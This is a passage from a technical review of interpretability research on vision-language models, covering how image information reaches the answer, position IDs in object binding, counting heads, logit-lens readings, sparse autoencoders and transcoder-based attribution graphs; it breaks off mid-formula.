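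This helps reconcile the two earlier experiments. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object was, which favour the direct route. Zhang and colleagues used six types of question. Three offered two possible answers, and two others required the model to compare or combine objects. The researchers noticed some direct flow only on the sixth type, open questions about an attribute.

The unused route can also serve as a backup. Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise and copied in only the question tokens' states from a normal run. The model still named the correct object 82% of the time and the correct relation 95%. Those states therefore contained enough information to name most objects, which is why blocking the direct route had so little effect on naming.

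However, knockout was informative about relations in photographs. Accuracy fell by 35 points when the question tokens could not attend to the image, compared with less than three points for naming. But blocking the next step, from the question tokens to the final position, lowered accuracy by less than two points. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the information instead travelled through formatting tokens, which they had not blocked.

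### The positions and heads that carry the information

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that image information reaches the answer through formatting tokens. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and analysed 200 correct answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most image information went to the marker that opens the model's turn and to the colon after it, where the answer begins. Little went to the words of the question. When only three tokens from this part of the prompt could receive image information, the answer's logit was 97.7% of its value when every text token could. Blocking only the final token, as Neo and colleagues did, therefore still lets image information reach the answer through nearby tokens.

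Kim and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads moved this information. Testing heads individually was not enough: in 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect. They instead blocked random groups of heads and fitted a linear formula to the answer's logit,

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

where $x$ has a 1 for each head that is working and a 0 for each that is blocked, and $\theta$ gives each head's contribution. The formula explained at least 77% of the variation in every model.

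Most of the important heads were in the middle and later layers. Their importance did not correlate significantly with their attention to the image, which is another reason not to treat attention as importance. A fairly small group of heads was enough to restore 80% of the logit, but removing 80% of it required blocking many more, so the network has spare routes. The model used similar heads for similar kinds of object, even when the prompt was worded differently. But the formula is linear, so it leaves out joint effects, as separate scores for image regions do.

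The heads also differ between tasks. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran models on photographs with an object digitally removed, replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the original photograph, and ranked the heads by how far each restored the answer. The ten most important heads for recognising an object and the ten most important for drawing its box had two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL3.5. Disabling the recognition heads still badly damaged the boxes, which suggests that the model has to identify an object before it can outline it. Liu and colleagues found a similarly small overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B between the heads for drawing boxes and those for judging relations.

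Feedforward layers are also part of the route. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to 500 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was present. They then restored one component at a time and measured how much of the lost probability of "yes" this recovered. The important feedforward outputs were at the object's visual tokens in early layers, at the object's name in the question in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. Attention at the last token mattered most in the middle layers.

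The objects were always present, so the correct answer was always "yes". A component that makes "yes" more likely for any object would therefore look important, even if it carried no information about the object the question asked about. Patching between a table and a chair, as in the earlier example, would avoid this problem.

### When the options are in the prompt

Multiple-choice questions give the model another place to combine image and text. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos with two nearly identical descriptions in Italian, one of them false. The 4,800 pairs covered space, causes and the order of events. The researchers blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the video at every layer and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two descriptions.

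For Qwen2.5-VL, the results on pairs about space and causes were:

| Part unable to attend to the video | Choices changed, space | Accuracy, space | Choices changed, causes | Accuracy, causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8% | +0.1 points | 5% | −0.8 points |
| Description A | 18% | −5.0 points | 15% | −7.9 points |
| Description B | 15% | −2.6 points | 11% | −4.9 points |
| Instruction and both descriptions | 26% | −11.8 points | 22% | −15.5 points |
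| Response | 8% | −0.4 points | 4% | +0.3 points |

Qwen2.5-VL scored 67% on space and 81% on causes with the video, and 54% and 62% without it. Blocking the instruction and both descriptions therefore removed most of the benefit of the video. LLaVA-OneVision showed the same pattern. Testa and colleagues conclude that visual information enters mainly through the options rather than the question. But their "question" was only the instruction to choose the correct description. Unlike a question about a white refrigerator, it named nothing in the video that the model could look for.

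A more detailed test found that nouns in the descriptions were among the words that most needed access to the video. Verbs mattered more for the order of events, but those results are hard to interpret because both models scored below 50% on the event-order pairs even with the full video. This was partly because they preferred some time expressions over others. On pairs with "while", they chose correctly only 13% and 17% of the time.

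### Where the studies agree on the order

Despite their differences, the studies suggest a broadly similar sequence:

| Event | Layers | Model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens take information from the whole image | 0–4 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Zhang and colleagues |
| Question tokens take information from relevant objects | Around 10 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Zhang and colleagues |
| Attention from the last token to the object rises sharply | Around 15 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Li and colleagues |
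| Blocking the object from the final token does most damage | 15–24 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Neo and colleagues |
| The correct relation becomes readable at the final token | After 19 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Liu and colleagues |
| The model increasingly favours the correct description | From about 22 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Testa and colleagues |

The layer numbers are not directly comparable, because the models differ in depth and the experiments measure different things. Testa and colleagues, for example, blocked attention at all layers at once, so their layer numbers show when a preference appeared rather than when the visual information arrived.

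Part of the agreement also follows from how these models work, since information that takes the indirect route has to reach the question tokens before the final position. Beyond that, the experiments show that information usually reaches the question tokens in the early and middle layers, and that the final position receives it in the middle and later ones. When the model names an object, the information often bypasses the question tokens.

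### The same route with different computations

A list of important layers, positions and heads is still localisation, but of parts of the network instead of parts of the image. Suppose that in both the same-colour and left-of models from earlier, information about the two objects moves to the question tokens at layer 10 and to the final position at layer 20. Blocking either step would make both models fail, so their route maps would be identical although their computations differ.

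Such maps can be useful without an explanation of how the model uses the information they locate. Li and colleagues took the outputs of the layers with the strongest effects and added them again at later layers, which reduced hallucinations on several benchmarks.

Salazar and colleagues' patching also shows what information travels, as well as the route it takes. For relations in photographs, they used an image and its mirror image, which swaps left and right but keeps the objects and their colours. Copying the question tokens' states from the model's run on one image into its run on the other usually changed the answer. Those states therefore contained information about which side an object was on, and the model used it.

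But this information could have got there in at least two ways. The question tokens may have collected the positions of the refrigerator and the table separately, after which the model compared them. Or the encoder may already have recorded the order of the objects, perhaps partly in background tokens, so the question tokens only had to retrieve it. In both cases, the information would pass through the same tokens, and swapping the mirror images would change the answer. Salazar and colleagues leave open whether the question tokens do any real reasoning or only gather features.

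Knowing how information travels to the answer helps narrow down where the model compares two positions. In Qwen3-VL-4B, once information about a relation has reached the question tokens, replacing the image tokens in later layers no longer changes the answer. Researchers looking for the comparison can therefore focus on the image tokens before that point and the question tokens around it, and check whether they contain two separate positions or a relation the model has already worked out.

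## How a model finds an object and retrieves its properties

To answer the kitchen question, a model has to keep track of which property belongs to which object and where each object stands, which researchers call binding. Representing a refrigerator, a table, white and brown without these links is not enough. Experiments on binding have given the most complete account so far of how a vision-language model uses a region, because they identify what the model looks up, in what order, and what it passes from one step to the next.

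### The binding problem

Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. A model that stored only the features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" for each picture could not tell the two apart or name the colour of the square. A model could instead store a separate feature for every combination, such as "red square", but ten colours and ten shapes make a hundred combinations, and real objects have many more than two properties.

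Earlier research found that text models attach a kind of label to each thing in a passage and use it to keep track of that thing's attributes. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's position as the label. The paper calls this a position ID, an internal index for where an object is in the scene that does not depend on what the object looks like. The model first identifies the relevant object's position and then retrieves the features found there.

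### Place first, features second

The experiments use a picture and an unfinished caption. For the red square and the blue circle, the caption would be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the correct next word is "blue". To continue correctly, the model has to find the object the caption leaves out.

Assouel and colleagues first gave a model pictures of six objects with captions that described five of them. They compared the model's hidden states at the final position, where it produces the next word. Around layers 19 and 20 of 28, the hidden states grouped by the location of the object missing from the caption, whatever it looked like. In layers 23 to 27, they grouped by that object's colour and shape.

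To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers went back to two objects and used activation patching. They ran the model on a second picture with the same caption, then copied the output of one head at the final position into the run on the first picture. They used two kinds of second picture, for which a head that carries the missing object's place and a head that carries its features should have different effects:

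| Second picture | If the head carries the place | If the head carries the features |
|---|---|---|
| Square and circle swap places | Answer moves towards "red" | No change |
| Green triangle replaces the circle | No change | Answer moves towards "green" |

Say the red square is on the left of the first picture and the blue circle is on the right. After the swap, the circle is still the missing object, but it is now on the left, so a head that carries the place outputs "left". When this output is copied into the model's run on the first picture, where the red square is on the left, the model should repeat the colour the caption has already mentioned. A head that carries features outputs "blue circle" for both pictures, so copying its output changes nothing. With the green triangle, the missing object's place stays the same but its features change, so copying the output of a feature head should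 change the answer and copying that of a place head should not.

For each head, they calculated a mediation score:

$$s = \bigl(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\bigr) - \bigl(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\bigr)$$

Here $M(c)[a]$ is the logit of the original answer $a$ in the normal run, $c^*$ is the patched run, and $a^*$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose "blue" has a logit of 9 and "red" a logit of 4 in the normal run, and patching changes these to 8 and 6. The score is (6 − 8) − (4 − 9) = 3. The model still answers "blue", but the patch has moved it towards "red", so the score can detect a head that is too weak to change the answer on its own.

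The heads with high scores for place were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and those with high scores for features were mainly in layers 21 to 27. Assouel and colleagues call the second group feature retrieval heads. These results are better evidence than a fall in accuracy would be, because each hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer. General damage to the model would be unlikely to make it favour "green" for a picture that contains nothing green.

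### Swapping the keys

If feature retrieval heads search by place, the keys of an object's patches must contain its position ID, since attention works by comparing queries with keys. Assouel and colleagues tested this by editing the keys alone:

1. Take pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid, all with different colours and shapes. Ask for the colour of one object, which the question identifies by its shape.
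2. For two places A and B, average the difference between the keys at B and the keys at A over many pictures. The objects vary from picture to picture, so their colours and shapes cancel out and the average, $D$, represents the difference in place.
3. In a new picture, add $D$ to the keys of the object at A and subtract it from the keys of the object at B:

$$K'_A = K_A + D, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D$$

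The edited keys mark the object at A as being at B, and vice versa. The picture and the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes on, are unchanged. A model that searches by place should then give the colour of the object at B when asked for the colour of the object at A. This swap had an efficacy of 93–99% in layers 21 to 28, depending on the pair of places, and was far less effective in earlier layers.

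In an extended version of the paper, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) edited the keys before the attention module marks their position, which it does by rotating each key by an amount that depends on the token's place in the grid. This left the position marking intact, and the swap still worked well in all six models they tried. The result suggests that the original edit did not work merely by interfering with that marking.

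### What a heat map would miss

When the model is about to name the blue circle, the feature retrieval heads attend mainly to the circle's patches, while the heads that work out its place attend mainly to the caption's words for the previous object, "red square". A heat map of attention from the final position would therefore highlight the circle. It would show where the model got the colour, but not how it chose that place, because it used the text to do so.

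The red square also matters, because the model needs its position ID to avoid describing the same object twice. Heads in layers 15 to 17 retrieve this ID by attending to the square's patches when the model processes the caption's words for the square. A map made by masking regions might highlight both objects, even though the model takes its answer from one and uses the other to determine what to leave out.

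The account is least complete on how the model chooses the place. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B to list four objects in a grid, it always listed them in reading order, from upper left to lower right. Some of the heads in the middle layers attended to the next object in this order instead of the one the caption was describing. The model might therefore select a place the caption has not covered, or it might move to the next place in order. For a caption in reading order, both methods choose the same object. It is still unknown how these heads work together.

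### Seven models and more realistic pictures

The extended version covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. It separates out a first stage, in which the model retrieves the position IDs of the prompt's objects at the caption's words. In the second stage, the model selects the target's ID, and in the third it retrieves the target's features. In Qwen2-VL, the heads for these stages were mainly in layers 12 to 16, 18 to 19, and 20 to 27, respectively.

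To test more realistic scenes, Assouel and colleagues generated pictures of two coloured animals on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. They estimated the position IDs for "left" and "right", subtracted one from the heads' signals and added the other. Every model then gave the wrong animal's colour more than 79% of the time, whichever of the three kinds of head they edited. That figure is for the best of the many combinations of edit strength and number of heads they tried. They also report that position IDs carry over to COCO photographs, where the IDs followed the order in which the model listed the objects.

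In the Qwen models, a position ID mostly represents an object's place relative to the other objects. In one experiment, groups of four objects appeared in different corners of a larger grid, so that one object was always at the centre of the picture but was sometimes at the upper left of its group and sometimes at the lower right. The models' hidden states followed that object's place in the group more closely than its place in the picture. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

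### Tracing errors to weak position IDs

Models make more binding errors when the objects in a picture share colours and shapes. If there are two red objects and two squares, "red" and "square" each match two places, which should make the right position ID harder to retrieve. In line with this, Assouel and colleagues found that the hidden states represented place less accurately in such pictures.

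They then tested whether this caused the errors. For each place, they averaged the selection heads' outputs from successful runs on pictures with distinct objects. They then inserted the average for the correct place into runs on the harder pictures. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the lost accuracy that this recovered.

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, after the edit | Loss recovered |
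|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

In the first version of the paper, a similar edit to Qwen2-VL-7B recovered about half of the loss. Weak position IDs therefore seem to cause some of the errors, but the claim that binding errors "can be traced directly" to them is too strong, because most of the loss remained in three of these four models. The edit also supplies the correct place, so it would help a model that had confidently selected the wrong place as well as one with weak position IDs.

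### Where the order comes from

Position IDs must originate in either the vision encoder or the language model. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, investigated which it is in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. Their questions resemble the kitchen one. A picture shows three squares in a row or a column, and the model completes a prompt such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

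They first confirmed that the model works out an order before it retrieves a colour. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question asks for the one on the left. A second picture has different colours, and its question asks for the square on the right, which is black. Cui and colleagues copied the final position's hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the results were:

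| Layer | Answer after patching | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that affected the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The order: third in the row |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour |

The answer "blue" is the informative one because it is wrong for both questions, and the model reaches it only by combining the order from one run with the colours from the other. All five models went through the same three phases, at somewhat different layers.

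Next, Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the visual tokens that leave the encoder and projector. It predicted from an object's token whether the object was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and it was almost always correct on new pictures. When they applied it to the background, it classified the strips above and below each object the same way as the object itself. By this measure, the tokens for the blank wall above the refrigerator would also encode the refrigerator's place in the order.

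To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers also patched the tokens, exchanging the left and right squares' information about order while keeping the colours the same. Replacing only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer, but replacing those on the strips as well did. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this worked even at the input to the language model. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues could replace an object's tokens with hardly any effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about left and right.

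However, the two interventions differ greatly in size. Qwen2-VL-7B divides each picture into 144 tokens, of which the two squares take up 8 and the two strips, each four tokens wide, take up 96. The experiment shows that the squares' tokens alone are not enough to change the order, but it does not show that background tokens matter more per token than object tokens.

The strips may be a by-product of how encoders mark position. Gemma's encoder adds a position vector to every patch at the start, and the strips are there before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder introduces position only through attention, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

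### A secondary source in the language model

Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's token vectors with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B. Guessing would give 33%.

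The models still did better than chance because the language model partly rebuilt the order in its middle layers. When the encoder's order information was gone, patching only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B did change the answer. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source of order information and that the language model is a secondary source that can act as a backup.

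In Pixtral-12B, however, patching the strips had no effect until layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which suggests that the language model builds the order itself. Pixtral-12B was also much worse at the task, with 55% accuracy on the squares. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patching the visual tokens had no effect at the input but did have one from the next layer onwards, so the order information apparently enters at least partly through the later DeepStack entries. But Du and colleagues found that the same model's answers about colour depended on the first entry alone. An object's colour and its position may therefore enter the language model by different routes.

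The vision network could also do more of this work if it had access to the question. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer trained with language as an additional input. Stages of binding and of finding the object appeared within its visual part.

### Object patches, background or words

The two studies agree that the model represents an object's position before its features, and they agree closely on which layers do this. They disagree about where in the image the position is stored. Assouel and colleagues conclude that position IDs are local to each object's patches, because editing the keys of those patches redirects the model. Cui and colleagues found that the object's tokens are not enough to represent its position without the background.

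The questions may partly explain this. In the key-swap experiment, the question names the object by its shape, and the edit is made in the layers where the model retrieves the colour. By then the model needs the position ID only for a final lookup. In the experiment with strips, the model first has to determine which square is to the left of another, and it may use the background to do so. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because the model computes keys from hidden states. Exchanging the squares' hidden states just before the lookup should therefore exchange their keys too, yet it did not reliably change the answer. Making both edits on the same questions would show whether the task or the type of edit causes the difference.

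Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, point to a third location: the words of the question. They placed objects in the cells of a four-by-four grid and recorded the hidden state $\phi$ at the object's name in a question such as "Is there a dog?" They then subtracted the average over all $m^2$ cells:

$$\Delta^{(o)}(i,j) = \phi(o; i,j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i',j'}\phi(o; i',j')$$

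The subtraction removes what the word "dog" has in common across pictures and leaves what depends on the cell. Averaging the result over many objects gives one vector per cell, called a spatial ID. In many of the models, the 16 vectors formed a rough grid.

To test whether the models use these vectors, the researchers added them to the hidden state of the object's name in questions about real photographs, choosing the vectors most likely to reverse the answer. Across 11 models, this switched the model's preference between "left" and "right" in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. The rate for random vectors is probably so high because the researchers made them about five times as long as the hidden state.

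The three locations are compatible if they belong to different stages. When Kang, Chen and colleagues swapped hidden states between a photograph and its mirror image, the image tokens affected the answer in early layers and the text tokens affected it in later ones. The objects' names mattered only in a narrow band of layers in between. This fits the first stage in Assouel and colleagues' account, where the words for an object receive its position ID from the image.

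### Strengthening the order in photographs

Cui and colleagues used COCO photographs to test whether order information from the encoder matters outside drawings. They asked the model whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. For the questions the model failed, they added the classifier's directions for place to every visual token and asked again. This corrected up to 54.5% of the errors without using any information about where the objects were.

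That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best strength for each question after seeing which one corrected it. They also report stricter versions:

| How they chose the strength | Qwen2-VL-2B, order | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma-3-4B, order | Gemma-3-4B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each question | 54.5% | 13.1% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Fixed, on the same errors | 42.6% | 13.1% | 26.8% | 7.7% |
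| Fixed, on other errors | 35% | 17% | 24% | 11% |

The last row combines the results for horizontal and vertical questions and includes only 52 errors for Qwen and 62 for Gemma. The directions for order still corrected about twice as many errors as random directions. The advantage was much clearer on simpler photographs with three objects, where the directions for order corrected 45% of Qwen's errors and 58% of Gemma's, compared with 0% and 13% for random directions.

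It is less clear why the method works. As Cui and colleagues write the formula, it adds the same vector to every visual token, so it does not change how tokens on the left differ from those on the right. The results are good evidence that these directions affect answers about space, but weaker evidence that the errors arose because the model represented the order too weakly.

### Few objects and one-word answers

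Most of this evidence comes from simple scenes. The drawings contain between two and sixteen objects on a plain background, and the realistic pictures contain two animals. The answer is usually one word, and Cui and colleagues instructed their models to reply with a single token. Their patching experiments used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

The pictures are this simple because patching needs closely matched pairs, which unmodified photographs cannot provide, as Cui and colleagues point out. A real kitchen has dozens of objects, some partly hidden, and it is unclear what counts as one place. A table with four chairs around it might have one position ID or five.

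Another model might solve the problem differently. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained small transformers to look up which item went with a coloured shape. Models trained only on text relied almost entirely on position in the sequence. After training on pictures of the same shapes, they relied mainly on matching content, even when given text again. The exact strategy varied with the vision encoder and even with the random starting weights. Assouel and colleagues found the same stages in all seven of their models, but these came from only two families.

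Within these limits, the account makes predictions a heat map cannot. If a model answers the kitchen question by the same steps, swapping the position IDs in the keys of the table and a chair should make it answer "chair". Replacing the brown table with a grey one should change what the feature retrieval heads carry, but not the place the model selects.

### Relations and comparisons

The account explains how a model retrieves a property from a place it has already selected. To answer the kitchen question, the model must also get from the refrigerator's place to the one on its right. Assouel and colleagues tested similar questions, such as which colour is directly to the left of a given object. They took position IDs from the caption task and added the ID for the correct place to the selection heads. Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve, so the models can use the same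 IDs in both tasks. But because the edit supplies the correct place, the experiment does not show how a model works out that place from the relation.

Kang, Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that models compare two places. They asked whether one object was near another or far from it, and changed only the first object's spatial ID. Shifting that ID to the right made "far" more likely when the second object was on the left, and less likely when it was on the right. This is the expected result if the model compares the two objects' places.

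Their simplified theory of left and right does not include such a comparison, however. It predicts the answer from the first object's place alone:

$$z_{L} - z_{R} \approx u \cdot \Delta(i,j)$$

Here $z_L$ and $z_R$ are the logits of "left" and "right", and $u$ is the difference between the vectors the model uses to score the two words. This would work for most photographs, where the object further left is also in the left half of the picture. It would fail if the refrigerator and the table were both in the left half and the question asked about the one further right.

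Models may compare the appearance of objects in more than one way. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tested models on matching shapes between two images. The second image's tokens can attend to the first image's, but not the reverse, so a direct comparison can't take place at the first image's tokens. The paper reports that blocking attention from the second image to the first in selected heads lowered accuracy on abstract squiggles by 15 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24 points in InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking the same heads' attention within the second image had much less effect. For pairs that the models could match by meaning, blocking attention between the images lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. Perhaps the models compare squiggles directly and compare familiar things by their names or categories. How the heads carry out the comparison is still unknown.

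### Counting

To count, a model must pick out each object and then combine them into a number. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) copied activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B between pictures with different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout, a method called patching. Before layer 15, patching the image tokens made the model answer with the other picture's number. From layer 15, the effect of patching the image tokens dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the final position rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had almost no effect.

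Che and colleagues also translated the output of individual heads into words. Some heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attended to the dots and produced words for numbers; the researchers call these routing heads. Others, which they call aggregation heads, were in later layers, paid little attention to the image and produced words that closely matched the final answer. The researchers consider finding a complete circuit out of reach because such models are so large and have so many backup heads.

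These roles don't explain how the model gets the count. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends equally to identical dots receives the same average whether there are three dots or five. The count must come from somewhere else, and it may already be present in the visual tokens. Che and colleagues note that a simple classifier can predict the count from such pictures with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed them. They attribute this to the simplicity of the pictures, since a classifier could, for example, use the total amount of black.

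Position IDs may help with counting, but the evidence is indirect. When Assouel and colleagues disabled the 250 highest-scoring of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 heads, the model's counting accuracy fell to zero. Disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. They prompted the model to list the objects before giving the total, so disabling the highest-scoring heads may have disrupted the listing. The lowest-scoring heads are also a weak comparison, since some may do little in any task.

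Counting in pictures also seems to be separate from counting in text. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the two activate almost entirely different heads. Accuracy on pictures fell sharply beyond five objects and was close to zero by 15, while accuracy on text stayed above 50%. *Getting to the Point* (2026) trained models to write down the coordinates of each object before giving the total. The number of coordinates was more accurate than the total the model gave, so some of the errors arose after the model had found the objects.

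## Breaking the computation into readable features and tracing their effects

The binding experiments worked because researchers had a specific idea, such as the position ID, and could build matched pictures to test it. For most questions about photographs, nobody knows in advance what to look for. Researchers can instead translate the model's internal vectors into features a person can recognise, then trace how those features affect one another and the answer. The translation shows what information a region makes available, and the tracing is an attempt to show what the model does with it.

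### Reading visual tokens as words

The simplest translation uses the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which Zhang and colleagues applied to the position that produces the answer, also works on visual tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of word $v_j$ for patch $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$p(v_j \mid h_i^{\ell}) = \frac{\exp\bigl((U h_i^{\ell})_j\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl((U h_i^{\ell})_k\bigr)}$$

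where $U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for words. A patch on the refrigerator might then give "refrigerator" a high probability.

In practice the words are often meaningless. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in late layers the top words for image patches were largely commas, "a" and "in". Removing a component that the patches' vectors shared with text in general changed the top words to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

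Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, measured how often such readings make sense. They showed GPT-5 an image with one patch marked, along with the lens's top five words, and asked whether any fitted. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, the logit lens gave a fitting word for 24% of visual tokens. It usually did worst in the early layers, because its matrix is meant for the last layer. The paper's own method instead compares a visual token with the hidden states of words in about three million short captions. For instance, a patch on a tall building was closest to "stories" in "building with many stories". This method gave a fitting word for 68% of tokens, so a token may still contain plenty of information when the logit lens gives no fitting word for it.

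The criterion is generous because a word also counted if it described something elsewhere in the image, so "table" would pass as a reading of the refrigerator's patch. The logit lens is also biased towards the word that would come next. For a patch showing the written word "couch", one of its readings was "potato". Krojer and colleagues did not study whether their readings affect the model's behaviour.

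### Readable information behind wrong answers

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens in *Encoded but Unused* to estimate how often a model has the right information and still answers wrongly. Their questions ask for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. If the right answer is "yellow", they check how many other colour words rank below "yellow" at the object's visual tokens. A simple classifier combines the results from all layers, and a second classifier checks for evidence of the object itself. Both models they tested, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receive the image before the question, so the visual tokens cannot have picked up a colour from the question's wording.

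By this measure, the evidence was readable in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the classifiers make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% by adding noise to the object and measuring how often the classifiers then found no evidence. The bounds are valid only if the classifiers would find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as they did with noise. That may not be true if they rely on other cues. For example, "red" might rank highly for a fire engine's tokens because fire engines are usually red, even if the encoder had lost the colour. Noise would also hide that the object is a fire engine, so the bounds would not account for this error.

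Veikherman and colleagues then made every text token attend more to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with readable evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, but more attention to the object usually did not correct the error, even when the lens could read the answer there.

### Sparse autoencoders

A vocabulary has no single word for many things that a vector might represent, such as the edge of a shiny surface. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of such things, called features. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands:

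$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The numbers in $f$ are the strengths of the features, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature's direction in the model's activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the second pushes the autoencoder to use as few features as possible. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

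Much of the recent work on vision-language models uses these features to control the model. *Dr. No* (2026) adjusts features associated with declining to answer, so that a model refuses questions that can't be answered from the image. *NeuronEye* (2026) groups visual features into concepts, selects the concepts relevant to the question and activates them in particular image patches. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies images that conflict with a model's prior expectations. It labels 50 features that are more active for such images "visual" and 50 that are less active "prior", then strengthens the visual features and weakens the prior ones.

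A feature name such as "white" describes when the feature is active, not what it causes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) draws the same distinction. Suppose the "white" feature is active at the refrigerator's tokens. The model might use it to choose this refrigerator over a black one, or the feature might have no effect on an answer about furniture. If strengthening the feature changed the answer, that would show that the model can respond to whiteness, but not that it normally does so for this question.

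In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Song, Lepori and Pavlick come closer to showing that a model uses a feature. They put the question before the image, so that the visual tokens could attend to it, and compared an object's tokens when the question was about that object and when it was about something else. The average difference was a direction that seemed to mark an object as relevant to the question. They then added this direction to the tokens of irrelevant objects. In one picture with a single green shape, adding it to a blue cross made Qwen2.5-VL-7B count two green shapes.

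After the researchers tuned the strength and layers of such edits, the edits changed about 60% of answers to counting questions and nearly all answers to yes-or-no and spatial questions. Directions from the drawings also worked on photographs. Here the researchers know what the direction is for, because they predicted the specific wrong answer it would produce. They still do not know how the model selects which object to mark when asked for the shape above the green square.

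### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network. To trace how one feature produces another, researchers also have to account for the feedforward layers, which transform their inputs in ways that are hard to follow. A transcoder is a sparse, readable approximation of one feedforward layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input.

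Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at the AI company Anthropic, used transcoders to build attribution graphs for text models. An attribution graph covers a single input and shows how strongly features act on each other and on the answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the method to Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google that represents each image as 256 visual tokens. They proceed as follows:

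1. Train a transcoder for each of the model's 34 feedforward layers. For a layer's input $x$, the transcoder computes
$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$
Each layer has about 164,000 possible features, but the transcoder keeps only the 48 strongest at each token and sets the rest to zero. The result is the sparse code.
2. Record what the transcoder misses:
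$$e(x) = MLP(x) - TC(x)$$
Here $MLP(x)$ is the real layer's output. The error $e(x)$ becomes a separate node in the graph.
3. Run the model on one image and prompt, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take in that run. The path from one feature to the input of another is then linear, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its effect.
4. For each pair of features, calculate the edge from the source $s$ to the target $t$:
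$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$
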